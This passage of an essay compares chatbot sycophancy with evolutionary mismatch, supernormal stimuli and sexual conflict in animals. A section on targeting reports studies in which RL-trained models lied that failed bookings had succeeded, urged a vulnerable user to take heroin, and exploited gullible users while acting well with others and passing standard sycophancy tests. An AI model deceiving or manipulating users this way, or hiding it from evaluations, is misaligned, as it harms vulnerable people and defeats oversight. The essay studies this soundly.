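Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how a bias grows during training, but used an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once with a judge whose scoring rules emphasised the value and once with a judge whose rules emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately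 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to show its opposite. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The theory predicts this steady growth, but the final difference is small, given that the researchers chose the values to produce one.

### Which cues training can amplify

In the formula for a yes-or-no feature, the factor *a*(1 − *a*) is largest when half the answers have the feature, and it is zero when all or none do. Ratings can therefore amplify a cue only if it varies among the model's answers. If a model never tells users that antibiotics cure colds, raters can't reward that answer, even if they would prefer it.

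Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts will hardly shift. This is true under moderate optimisation. In the table above, a model that starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time agrees only 3 per cent of the time at strength 2. At strength 10 it agrees 60 per cent of the time, because the exponential factor eventually outweighs the low starting probability. Confidence protects a model from strong optimisation only if agreeing answers almost never come up in training.

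A preference is therefore exploitable only if raters respond to a cue and the cue appears in some of the model's answers but not in others. Praise, warmth and length probably meet the second condition almost everywhere, since a model can praise a poem a little or a lot without contradicting anything it has learned. Denials of well-known facts seldom meet it, so the same bias among raters should change a model's tone more than its statements about settled facts. This inference rests on the formula alone. Evolutionary history may help predict how raters respond, but not how much a model's answers vary.

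### Learning which users to please

The theorem applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt may contain information about the user. If a model can tell which users reward agreement, training can teach it to agree with them and correct everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

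The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training, in four settings. The model counselled people with problems such as addiction, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people who were considering a harmful act for the first time, and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round of training, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also encouraged a restaurant worker who had survived an overdose to take a little heroin before a critic's visit.

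In those runs, a harmful answer could earn a high rating from every simulated user. Williams and colleagues call such users gameable. In another experiment in the counselling setting, only 2 per cent of users were gameable and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model saw notes on each user's history and character, which portrayed the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved appropriately with the others. The reward formula in the first section treats a minority of raters only as variation around a shared score, but here the model could recognise the minority, and their ratings determined the answers they received.

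Notes describing a user as gullible make gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other signals, with half the users gameable. In one version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Two harder versions had no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. The model made more mistakes in these versions. About 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent with other users.

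Standard tests did not detect the targeting. On one sycophancy test, the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored 0.13, against 0.14 before training. Filtering the training data had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations, the counselling model still learned from the remaining borderline cases to give openly harmful advice. The booking model stopped lying about its bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

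The users in these experiments were simulated. The gameable ones rewarded harmful answers far more consistently than most people would, and users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience at first. The results also apply less to paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. But many chatbots store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

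*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, adds some evidence from real users. The developers tried to predict which answers would earn a thumbs up. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, during pleasantries such as "have a good night", so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended not to click on clarifying questions, which led the predictions to favour long answers over questions. The developers decided against training directly on predicted clicks and used them only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

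In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four simulated settings and trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in the counselling setting (rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84), but more in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts' wording. The counselling prompt cast the model as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable, and larger models responded with more caution. In the advice setting, the only sign of a gameable user was a validation-seeking writing style, which larger models were better at detecting and exploiting.

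Their training method compared five answers to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while the safety-trained versions of the same models exploited them very little. Safety training seems to have protected users by making harmful answers too rare to reinforce. But this protection was hard to judge in advance. Three models from one family showed no exploitation at the start, yet one of them ended up exploiting gameable users more than the family's two smallest models did, so a cue that seems absent from a model's answers before training may only be rare.

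## Evolutionary mismatch and exaggerated cues

Training can amplify a cue only if raters respond to it. Many animals respond strongly to cues that no longer benefit them. Male jewel beetles, for example, sometimes try to mate with beer bottles instead of females, because the bottles exaggerate a female's colour, gloss and size. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents the beetles as a case of evolutionary mismatch. Human raters may have similar responses, but a plausible story about the past is not enough to show that they do.

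### What a claim of mismatch has to show

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines mismatch as a trait doing harm in an environment other than the one in which it evolved. The harm can be to reproduction or only to welfare. The trait need not have been useful in its original environment. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals, perhaps because fearlessness left them free to do other things or because nothing selected against it. Either way, there is a mismatch once predatory mammals arrive.

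*The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) defines mismatch differently. It applies the term only to adaptations, meaning traits that natural selection kept because they solved a problem of survival or reproduction. It does not require harm if the cues that reach the trait have changed, and its examples include contraception.

Neither definition quite fits exploitable preferences. If a preference never had a function, its history can't tell us which cues once signalled a benefit, and if it does no harm, nobody is exploiting it. The useful definition combines both restrictions: a trait that served its bearers in past environments and serves them badly in a new one. To establish a case, a researcher has to show four things:

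1. The trait helped its bearers survive or reproduce in the environment where it evolved.
2. The environment has since changed, either in the cues that reach the trait or in the results of acting on them.
3. The trait now has a cost.
4. The change in the environment causes that cost by way of the trait.

Lloyd and colleagues add that a researcher should say which population evolved the trait and, ideally, give evidence that the trait is heritable. They treat confirmation as a matter of degree.

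### Insects that mistake solar panels for water

Aquatic insects meet these requirements unusually well. Sunlight reflected from water becomes horizontally polarised, so its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. According to *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, insects have long used this light to find the water where they feed, mate and lay eggs. Asphalt, glass and solar panels polarise light more strongly than water does. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) report in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* that natural water polarises 30 to 70 per cent of the light it reflects, while man-made objects commonly polarise 80 to 99 per cent. An insect that flies towards the strongest signal may therefore pass over a pond and lay its eggs on a solar panel.

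Experiments that altered the panels provide the evidence for the causal link. Lloyd and colleagues describe work from 2010 in which Gábor Horváth and his team added non-polarising white borders, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects. In *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, researchers covered panels with a layer that copied the surface of rose petals, and horseflies and mayflies showed almost no interest in them.

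An insect that lays its eggs on glass is clearly harmed, but the effect on whole populations is less certain. According to Enviweb, the 2010 study measured attraction, not effects on reproduction or predation. Not all aquatic insects make the mistake, either. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues set out trays with strongly or weakly polarising surfaces, with and without water, at sites in Mexico that ranged from a nature reserve to a town. At every site, only some of the local dragonfly and damselfly species were drawn to the traps. So even when biologists understand the cue and its history, they have to test which species it will mislead.

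### A disputed case in humans

Li and colleagues describe a human example for which the evidence is much weaker. In 2014 Jennifer Hahn-Holbrook and Martie Haselton proposed that postpartum depression results from mismatch. Compared with mothers in traditional societies, mothers in modern ones often have less help from relatives, breastfeed less, get less sunshine and exercise, and eat less omega-3 fat. Each of these conditions increases inflammation, which may activate a mechanism that evolved to make people less active when they are ill or under stress.

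Edward Hagen had suggested in 1999 that postpartum depression is an adaptation rather than a malfunction. In his account, it leads a mother to invest less in her baby when she lacks support or the baby is unhealthy. Both hypotheses predict more depression among mothers without support, and the correlational data fit both.

To separate Hagen's hypothesis from the mismatch hypothesis, researchers would need to study cases where their predictions differ. Hagen's hypothesis implies that mothers' depression should follow the baby's prospects even in a traditional society, where mothers have plenty of sun and exercise, while the mismatch hypothesis gives less reason to expect this. A taste for empty praise raises a similar difficulty because it too may not be a mistake.

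### Supernormal stimuli

The beer bottle is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue it imitates. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous through his work on herring gull chicks, which peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow bill to get food. He showed the chicks models of the parent's head and counted their pecks. In experiments he published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950, the chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white bands than at the shape of a real bill. Hailman later adapted the method for laughing gulls, using coloured cardboard, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*.

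Tinbergen's best-known finding, that chicks prefer a red patch to other colours, was right, but his original data did not show it. In an abstract that Machteld (2013) reposted, the biologist Carel ten Cate reports that successive accounts of the study moved further from those data. When ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*, they found, as Tinbergen originally had, that chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one. But Tinbergen had not shown every colour equally often. Once the researchers did so, the chicks tended to prefer red.

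### Why a response can overshoot

The ancestors of gull chicks never encountered banded rods, so natural selection cannot have favoured a preference for them. The most likely explanation is generalisation, the tendency to respond to new things according to their similarity to familiar ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on animals from insects to birds and found much the same patterns throughout.

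One of these patterns is peak shift. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a greenish light of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at a slightly yellower one of 560. In later tests without food, the birds pecked most at around 540, a colour that had never earned them anything. A theory that Kenneth Spence had published in 1937 explains why. Reward builds up a tendency to respond that is strongest at 550 and fades on either side, while the absence of reward builds up an opposing tendency around 560. The bird's response is the difference between them, for example

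$$R(x) = e^{-(x-550)^2/200} - 0.8\,e^{-(x-560)^2/200}$$

where *x* is the wavelength and the widths and the factor of 0.8 are invented for illustration. At 550 the response is 0.51, because the opposing tendency cancels nearly half of it. At 545 it is 0.62. The peak has moved away from the unrewarded colour, although the bird learned nothing about 545 directly. At 520 the response is only 0.01, so in this example a moderate exaggeration works and an extreme one fails. Responses to intensity, such as the loudness of a sound, often behave differently and go on rising beyond the familiar range.

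*A century of generalization* concludes that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. If so, the direction in which exaggerating a cue strengthens the response depends on what the animal had to distinguish the cue from. A person who has only had to distinguish praise from criticism might respond most to extravagant praise, while someone who has also been deceived by flatterers has a reason to distrust it and should respond most to milder praise. This is an inference from animal research, but it fits the common experience that compliments can be excessive.

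In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak showed that even small artificial neural networks can acquire a preference for exaggerated cues. They simulated mutation and selection, keeping the networks that were best at recognising the image of a long-tailed male bird and ignoring other images. Some of the resulting networks responded even more strongly to males with longer tails than any they had been shown. The simulation had not selected for this preference, but a male with such a tail could have exploited it.

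Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that biologists were drawing too much from such simple networks. An animal recognises a mate using a far more complicated brain, and often several senses at once, so a bias found in a small network may not appear in the animal. Enquist and Arak's result shows that selection for recognition alone can create a preference for exaggeration, but not how often it has done so.

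### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

A reward model also has to generalise, because it learns from comparisons of fairly ordinary answers and then scores whatever the chatbot writes in training. Suppose raters have compared answers with no compliments, one or two, and an answer with one more compliment wins 62 per cent of the time. A reward model that adds 0.5 for each compliment would fit these choices well. It would also score an answer with ten compliments 5 points above one with none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means more than 99 per cent of raters should prefer the answer with ten. No rater has seen such an answer, and most would probably find it absurd.

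Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the general problem at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. The experiment was not designed to isolate exaggerated cues, and a reward model can score unfamiliar answers wrongly for other reasons.

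The comparison with gull chicks fails when a reward model wrongly predicts what raters prefer. The chick itself prefers the banded rod, but a rater might recoil from an answer with ten compliments that the reward model scores highly. Developers can test whether a bias comes from raters or from the reward model by showing people the answers that the model scores highest. The new comparisons will correct the reward model if people reject those answers, but will reinforce the bias if people prefer them. Evolutionary history can help predict raters' preferences, but is of little help in predicting a reward model's errors.

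Developers usually build a reward model from a language model whose training text included many descriptions of flatterers, so it may already give a low score to a grovelling answer with ten compliments. Enquist and Arak's networks had no such earlier training. A strong drift penalty also makes such unfamiliar answers rarer.

### How AI engages social motives

Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, apply evolutionary mismatch to AI. They discuss five motives that, on their account, evolved to deal with recurring social problems: self-protection, finding a mate, keeping a mate, gaining status, and affiliation (forming and maintaining friendly ties). Particular cues activate each motive. Being left out of a group, for instance, activates affiliation and prompts people to repair their relationships. AI can now imitate many such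 cues.

Their section on affiliation is mostly about political content. They cite experiments in which readers found AI-written imitations of news stories as credible as real ones and judged credibility largely by whether the outlet's politics matched their own. The evolutionary explanation, that an ancient motive to fit in with one's group makes people accept such stories, is conjecture, because partisans who had simply learned to trust their own side would give the same answers.

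Lim and colleagues argue that AI threatens people's status by competing for their jobs. They cite an experiment in which people felt their status threatened by machines that outperform humans. They also suggest that anxiety about obsolete skills may lead people to neglect friendships or put off having families, but acknowledge that there is little research on this.

Lim and colleagues do not discuss ratings or sycophancy, so applying their account to flattery goes beyond what they claim. They note that high regard from others brings resources and allies. If that was also true for our ancestors, praise may have been a cue of rising status, and agreement a cue that the speaker was an ally. A chatbot can supply both cues without improving the user's standing among other people. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the studies Lim and colleagues cite do not test it.

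Lim and colleagues also predict distrust, because people may treat a humanlike machine as a stranger from another group. Some experiments with robots show this kind of wariness. Attachment and distrust could both occur, in different people or situations, but the theory does not predict which one a particular chatbot will produce.

### Explanations invented after the fact

The main objection to evolutionary explanations of behaviour is that this flexibility lets anyone invent one once the result is known. For example, someone could explain why users like flattery by saying that praise was once a sign of allies, but if users had disliked it, the same person could have said that praise was a sign of manipulators. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their distinctive features.

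Lim and colleagues use the human tendency to see minds in nonhuman things to help explain why people distrust AI. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) uses much the same tendency to explain why ethicists worry about AI more than he thinks they should. He mentions that it can also lead users to become attached to chatbots. He admits he has no concrete data on whether ethicists are especially prone to it.

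Lloyd and colleagues reply that a just-so story is only a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet. Every hypothesis starts that way, and evolutionary ones are no harder to test in principle than others. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses all evolutionary hypotheses, but it does not defend a hypothesis that no test could count against.

A claim of mismatch becomes testable when its supporters specify in advance a cue, a direction of effect and a result that would prove them wrong. They also need evidence of the cue's past function that is independent of the behaviour they want to explain. Such evidence is easy to get for the aquatic insects because ponds still exist. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues, for example, predicted that dragonflies from places with more artificial polarisation would be better at avoiding traps, but they found few differences between the sites. They offered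 several possible reasons, such as weak selection or the use of other cues, but these are new hypotheses that need their own tests.

A researcher who thinks that praise from a chatbot works through the status motive could predict that raters will reward a compliment on their ability more than an equally pleasant remark about the weather. She could test this by adding one or the other to otherwise identical answers. If raters rewarded the remark about the weather just as much, that would count against the status explanation. If they rewarded the compliment more, she would still have to rule out the possibility that people learn to value praise as they grow up.

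Few studies have directly tested mismatch in humans, as O, Aspden and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the gap*. To make such tests easier, they developed a 36-item questionnaire that measures how far a person's way of life departs from ancestral conditions. Scores were associated with physical and mental health, but the association cannot show that mismatch is the cause, because a bad diet and a lack of exercise would harm people whatever their ancestors did. The ancestral standard was also hard to convey. In a pilot study, 15 participants judged that 88 of the 89 draft items did not adequately capture how natural a person's surroundings were. The researchers decided that the idea was too abstract for the participants and used only their ratings of clarity.

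Much of this research comes from a small group of authors. Li and van Vugt helped develop the questionnaire, and Lim, Yong and Tan all worked on the review that describes the jewel beetles. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Differences between cultures

If all humans share an evolved preference, some form of it should appear in every society. Joseph Henrich and colleagues looked for such regularities in 15 small-scale societies using the ultimatum game, and published their first results in 2001. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People in every society shared some of the money, but they differed widely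 in what they treated as a suitable share.

Responses to praise also vary, and they can change quickly. In 1993 the linguist Rong Chen reported that Chinese students in Xi'an overwhelmingly rejected compliments, while American students were much readier to accept them. When Chen and Dafu Yang repeated the survey in Xi'an in 2008, students there overwhelmingly accepted compliments. Fifteen years is too short for genetic change to explain the shift. But replies to compliments partly reflect manners, so the students in the earlier survey may have enjoyed the praise they rejected.

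Differences like these do not rule out an evolved preference, because natural selection can produce traits that adjust to local conditions. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of skin that tans in strong sun. Biologists know what makes skin tan, and someone who claims that an evolved taste for praise is strong in one society and weak in another must likewise identify what adjusts it. Otherwise the claim will again fit any result.

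For the same reason, ratings from one country cannot show that a preference is universal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets, and the five-country dataset differed from the other two. Culture may be one reason, but the datasets also had different users and prompts.

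## Sexual conflict and signals that exploit the receiver

Many animals gain from another animal's mistake, and natural selection can then favour whatever provokes it. When decorated crickets mate, for example, the male gives the female a lump of jelly, and his sperm passes into her body while she eats. *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects* (Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle, 2006) reports that the jelly has no detectable effect on her survival, egg size or lifetime reproduction. A solar panel, by contrast, gains nothing when a mayfly lays its eggs on the glass. Training on ratings is closer to the cricket's case, because it favours any answer that raters score highly, including one they score highly by mistake.

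### Why mates have different interests

The biologist Geoff Parker defined sexual conflict as "a conflict between the evolutionary interests of individuals of the two sexes" (quoted in DeLecce and Shackelford, 2026, *Sexual Conflict*). *Reappraising Sexual Coevolution and the Sex Roles* recounts that he developed the theory in 1979 after years of watching dung flies mate. Citing Göran Arnqvist and Locke Rowe, Ryan (2023, *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind*) traces the conflict to females' greater investment in each egg. Extra matings usually add more to a male's reproduction than to a female's, so selection favours males that mate often and females that mate carefully.

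Suppose a female raises ten young if she mates once, but only eight if a second male persuades her to mate again, because the extra mating takes time and energy. If the second male fathers half of the eight, he gains four young and she loses two. Genes that make males persuasive will spread, even though each extra mating reduces the total number of young.

*Gendered conflict in the human family* measures the extent of sexual conflict by the distance between the female's best outcome and the male's. In the example, the female does best if she mates once, while the male does best if she mates twice. The distance is zero only in rare cases such as obligatory lifelong monogamy, where neither partner can have young with anyone else.

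### Manipulation and mind-reading

In *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) explained how one animal comes to have this power over another. Animals benefit from predicting what others will do, which they called mind-reading. A dog that retreats when a rival bares its teeth avoids many bites. But the rival can then win a bone by baring its teeth even when it doesn't intend to fight. They wrote that mind-reading gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Retreating still benefits the dog overall, because bared teeth often do precede a bite, and a dog that ignored them would suffer more than one that sometimes lost a bone to a bluff.

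Receivers can also become sceptical. Hurd points out that if every animal signalled that it was incredibly strong, the others would presumably evolve to ignore the signal. According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Krebs and Dawkins argued that conflicting interests lead to an arms race between manipulators and sceptics, with signals that take more and more effort to produce. Animals with common interests have no reason to doubt each other and can use signals that take little effort, or "conspiratorial whispers".

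In sensory exploitation, a signal evolves because it triggers a response that the receiver already had for another reason. A sensory trap is a version in which the signal imitates something else that matters to the receiver, such as food. Endler and Basolo (1998) treat both as cases of pre-existing bias, a general name for any preference older than the signal that benefits from it.

### A food gift that works on the wrong species

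The cricket's jelly seems to be a sensory trap. During mating the male attaches a small capsule of sperm, surrounded by the jelly, to the female. She pulls off the jelly and spends about 40 minutes eating it, then usually removes the capsule and eats that too. A male that provides less jelly transfers less sperm, because the female reaches the capsule sooner.

To test whether the jelly exploits an older taste, Scott Sakaluk gave it to female house crickets, whose males offer no gift. Each female mated twice with the same male of her own species, and after one of the matings Sakaluk offered her a jelly taken from a decorated cricket. Females left the sperm capsule in place longer when they had the jelly to eat. House crickets have no history of receiving such gifts, so their response must have another origin, probably an ordinary appetite.

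In the same experiment, Sakaluk unexpectedly found that females that received no jelly at their first mating were more likely to mate again the next day. Of these 17 females, 14 did so, compared with 7 of the 16 that had eaten a jelly. A delay benefits the first male because his sperm faces less competition, but female crickets generally produce more or healthier young if they mate repeatedly. The jelly might contain a substance that suppresses the female's interest in mating, or the extra sperm might have caused the delay.

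Sakaluk and colleagues therefore repeated the test while keeping the sperm capsule attached for the same time in both groups. In one version, the females could hide from males in a large tank with shelters. House crickets that had eaten the jelly mated again after a median of 70 minutes of courtship, compared with 17 minutes for those that had not. Decorated crickets, whose ancestors had eaten such gifts for many generations, took a median of about 4 minutes whether or not they had eaten the jelly.

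The researchers concluded that male decorated crickets make a substance that once delayed their mates, and that the females have evolved resistance to it. This explains both results, but they inferred the substance from the females' behaviour. Virgin house crickets also showed no delay. Because the researchers compared only two species, some other difference between them could be responsible for the results.

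### The chase-away model

The cricket experiments were a test of a model that Brett Holland and William Rice published in 1998. They called it chase-away selection, and it runs as follows:

1. Females already respond to some stimulus for reasons unrelated to courtship.
2. A male trait that triggers this response appears, and it spreads because it wins matings.
3. Females that respond to it mate too often, at the wrong time or with the wrong males, and leave fewer young.
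4. Females that respond less do better, so resistance spreads.
5. Males now need a stronger version of the trait to get the same response, and the cycle returns to the third step.

According to Sakaluk and colleagues, two predictions distinguish this model from older explanations of male display:

| Explanation | Females' attraction to the trait over time | Effect of the attraction on females' reproduction |
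| --- | --- | --- |
| Showy males offer resources or good genes | Increases | Raises it |
| The trait suits the female's senses | Stays the same | None, at worst |
| Chase-away | Decreases | Lowers it |

Holland and Rice described their model in words, and others later gave it mathematical form. In a simple version, the chance that a female responds to a signal of strength *x* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - t)}}$$

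where *t* is her threshold, the strength at which she responds half the time, and *k* is her sensitivity to differences in the signal. With a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 3, she responds to a signal of 4 about 73 per cent of the time. If resistance raises the threshold to 5, the same signal works 27 per cent of the time, and the male has to reach 6 to recover his old success. This is the escalation that Holland and Rice had in mind.

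A female could also become less sensitive to the signal. Rowe and colleagues (2005) consider females with lower sensitivity, including some whose sensitivity is weakly negative, so that a stronger signal slightly reduces their response. If the threshold is 5 and sensitivity falls to 0.1, raising the signal from 4 to 6 increases the response only from 48 to 52 per cent. Because the female is now nearly indifferent, the male gains almost nothing by exaggerating, and the race stops.

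Perception can also slow the race. Male túngara frogs attract females with a whine, to which they can add up to seven short notes called chucks. Adding one chuck makes the call about five times as attractive. Ryan describes experiments in which females chose between two loudspeakers playing calls that differed only in the number of chucks. The ratio of chucks explained 84 per cent of the variation in how strongly females preferred one call, and the absolute difference explained 12 per cent. Adding a second chuck therefore helps a male far more than adding a sixth. Bats that eat the frogs also prefer calls with chucks and compare the numbers by ratio, which suggests that this way of comparing is a common feature of brains rather than an adaptation for choosing mates.

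### Disputes over the evidence

Rowe and colleagues cite breeding experiments and comparisons between species in which the two sexes seem to have evolved in an arms race. The general pattern has support, but it is much harder to show that a particular ornament arose by chase-away.

Resistance is hard to tell from preference. A female who ignores short tails and accepts long ones may be resisting all but the strongest manipulation, or she may just like long tails. Gil Rosenthal and Maria Servedio raised this objection in 1999. Rice and Holland conceded that a test at a single point in time might not separate the two, but replied that comparisons between related species could. Also in 1999, Thomas Getty argued that the supposed manipulation was an honest but somewhat noisy signalling system. William Eberhard later compared the sexual anatomy of many insects and spiders and failed to confirm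 the predictions of sexual conflict.

The cricket study answers the first objection better than most studies do, because it compares a species that has received the gifts with one that has not. It also raises the question of why males still make the substance if females no longer respond to it. Sakaluk and colleagues suggest that some females may still be susceptible, or that the substance may also make the jelly tastier.

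### A trap that may have become honest

Manipulation does not always lead to escalation. In one group of small Mexican fish, males of some species have a yellow band along the edge of the tail. The band looks like a wriggling worm or insect larva when the tail moves. Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005) compared six species in the group, from those with no band to those with a conspicuous one.

Females of every species spent more time near males with a bright band, even in species whose males had none and the researchers had to paint one on. The attraction therefore probably evolved before the band. In species without a conspicuous band, both sexes also bit at the band as if it were food. Fish of one such species attacked a banded tail before a real larva when given the choice, so the band worked as a supernormal stimulus. But in two of the three species with conspicuous bands, the fish did not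 bite at the standard band, though one of these two species did bite at the even brighter band of another species.

The females of these species had apparently stopped treating the band as food, but they still found it attractive in a mate. A female that became less responsive to everything yellow and wriggling would have missed real meals, so telling the band apart from food was the better solution.

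The band also harms the male that carries it. In one species the damaged area of tail averaged 5.1 square millimetres in males and 1.6 in females, and most of the damage was to the band. Males that regrew more tissue after the researchers clipped their fins tended to lose more weight. Macías Garcia and Ramirez conclude that a trap has evolved into an honest signal, since only a male in good condition could bear the burden of displaying it. However, they did not measure whether females who choose such males have healthier young, and a burden can make a signal honest only if it is harder for a male in poor condition to bear. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, more cautiously calls the evolution of a trap into an honest signal an intriguing possibility.

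### Deception about commitment

Evolutionary psychologists have applied the same ideas to men and women. A man who wants a brief affair may pretend to want a lasting relationship, and in the ancestral past a woman who believed him risked raising a child alone. Women can also deceive men. Li and Yong (2017) report in *Sexual Conflict in Mating Strategies* that women are more likely than men to say they have smiled or flirted to get special treatment from someone who did not interest them.

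The psychologist David Buss uses the term strategic interference for anything one person does that obstructs another's preferred way of finding or keeping a mate. In his theory, anger and distress at deception help people defend themselves against it. *Sex, lies, and strategic interference* (2005) reports similar patterns of distress at specific forms of deception in surveys of 217 Americans and 200 Germans. The surveys show that deception upsets people, which almost any theory would predict.

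Li and Yong describe a case from the late 1990s, when the supermarket chain Safeway required its staff to smile, make eye contact and greet customers by name. Some male customers responded by propositioning, touching or following female employees, five of whom filed formal complaints. These men may have treated the required smiles as signs of personal interest.

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, tried to predict which signals people would doubt. Their starting point is that a smoke alarm should give some false alarms, because missing a fire is so much worse. Suppose trusting an insincere suitor costs a woman $c_t$ and doubting a sincere one costs her $c_d$. Trusting him is the better choice only if the probability *p* that he is sincere satisfies

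$$p > \frac{c_t}{c_t + c_d}$$

If wrongly trusting a man does a woman nine times as much harm as wrongly doubting him, she should trust him only when she is more than 90 per cent sure of his commitment. Haselton and Buss used this reasoning to predict that women underestimate men's commitment. They also predicted that men overestimate women's sexual interest, because missing a chance to reproduce was worse for men than being rejected.

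The formula also exposes a gap in the argument, because a woman could judge a man's sincerity accurately and still wait until she was 90 per cent sure. McKay and Efferson distinguish this cautious behaviour from biased belief, and regard the claim about belief as the theory's only really new one. That claim holds only if something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs and then acting cautiously on them.

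In their first study, Haselton and Buss asked 217 students to rate statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. Women's average rating of men's avoidance of commitment was 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, and men's was 3.96. The second study, with 289 students, added ratings of oneself. On scales from −3 to 3, the averages were:

| Who gave the rating | Men's commitment | Women's sexual interest |
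| --- | --- | --- |
| The other sex | −1.27 | 0.12 |
| The same sex, about others | −0.99 | −0.34 |
| The same sex, about themselves | 0.55 | −1.69 |

As the theory predicted, women rated men's commitment lower than men rated either their own or other men's, and men rated women's sexual interest higher than women rated either their own or other women's. But the true values are unknown, and both sexes evidently describe themselves favourably. Men rated themselves 1.54 points more committed than other men, a far larger gap than the 0.28 points between women's ratings of men and men's ratings of other men.

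### Later tests and rival explanations

Other evidence for women's scepticism is mixed. DeLecce and Shackelford cite research in which postmenopausal women were less likely to underestimate commitment. This fits the theory because they can no longer become pregnant, but older women also differ from students in experience and upbringing. *Misperception of Romantic and Sexual Interests*, a thesis, found that women underestimated men's romantic interest only when the women were students and the men were their friends.

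In a later online experiment with 168 people, women rated men's commitment lower than men rated their own, but no lower than men rated other men's. When women imagined a man who cancelled his plans to help his partner and stayed up late to discuss her problems, the gap with men's self-ratings disappeared. If women are sceptical, they seem to be reassured when a man gives up time or sleep for his partner.

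Researchers have tested men's overestimation of sexual interest far more often. One social explanation is that boys grow up learning to be sexual and girls to be coy, and another is that men learn it from films in which reluctant women give in. A third is projection, in which people assume that others share their own level of interest. Haselton and Buss argued against a general tendency of men to see situations as sexual, because women also overestimated men's interest compared with men's own reports. As they had predicted, men saw less sexual interest in their sisters than in other women. But women also saw less in their brothers, which Haselton and Buss had not predicted, so the result may reflect how people think about siblings.

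Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest*, provide the most serious evidence against the evolutionary account. They arranged 3,850 three-minute meetings between 1,226 students, who then rated their own sexual interest in each partner and the interest they thought the partner had in them. Men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did on a 7-point scale, controlling for the interest their partners reported. After the researchers also controlled for people's own interest in the partner, their openness to casual sex and how attractive they rated themselves, the difference fell to 0.03.

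People's guesses in this study depended about seven times as strongly on their own interest as on their partner's. Projection could explain the difference between men and women without any special adaptation in men, though Lee and colleagues do not rule out other causes. Selection might also have produced the difference by making men more interested. The study concerned sexual interest and did not test women's scepticism about commitment.

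The theory may not require a sharp difference between the sexes. Al-Shawaf (2016), in *Could there be a male commitment skepticism bias?*, argues that it is also consistent with men doubting women's commitment and women overestimating men's sexual interest. This version follows more closely from the theory's reasoning about which errors do more harm, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers can measure that harm independently.

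### What applies to chatbots

Chatbot use may resemble sexual conflict in having a conflict of interest, signals that take little effort to send, and receivers who can learn. But chatbots do not mate with their users or have young, and users cannot evolve resistance to them over a few years. The comparisons that follow are inferences, since none of the biological studies involved chatbots.

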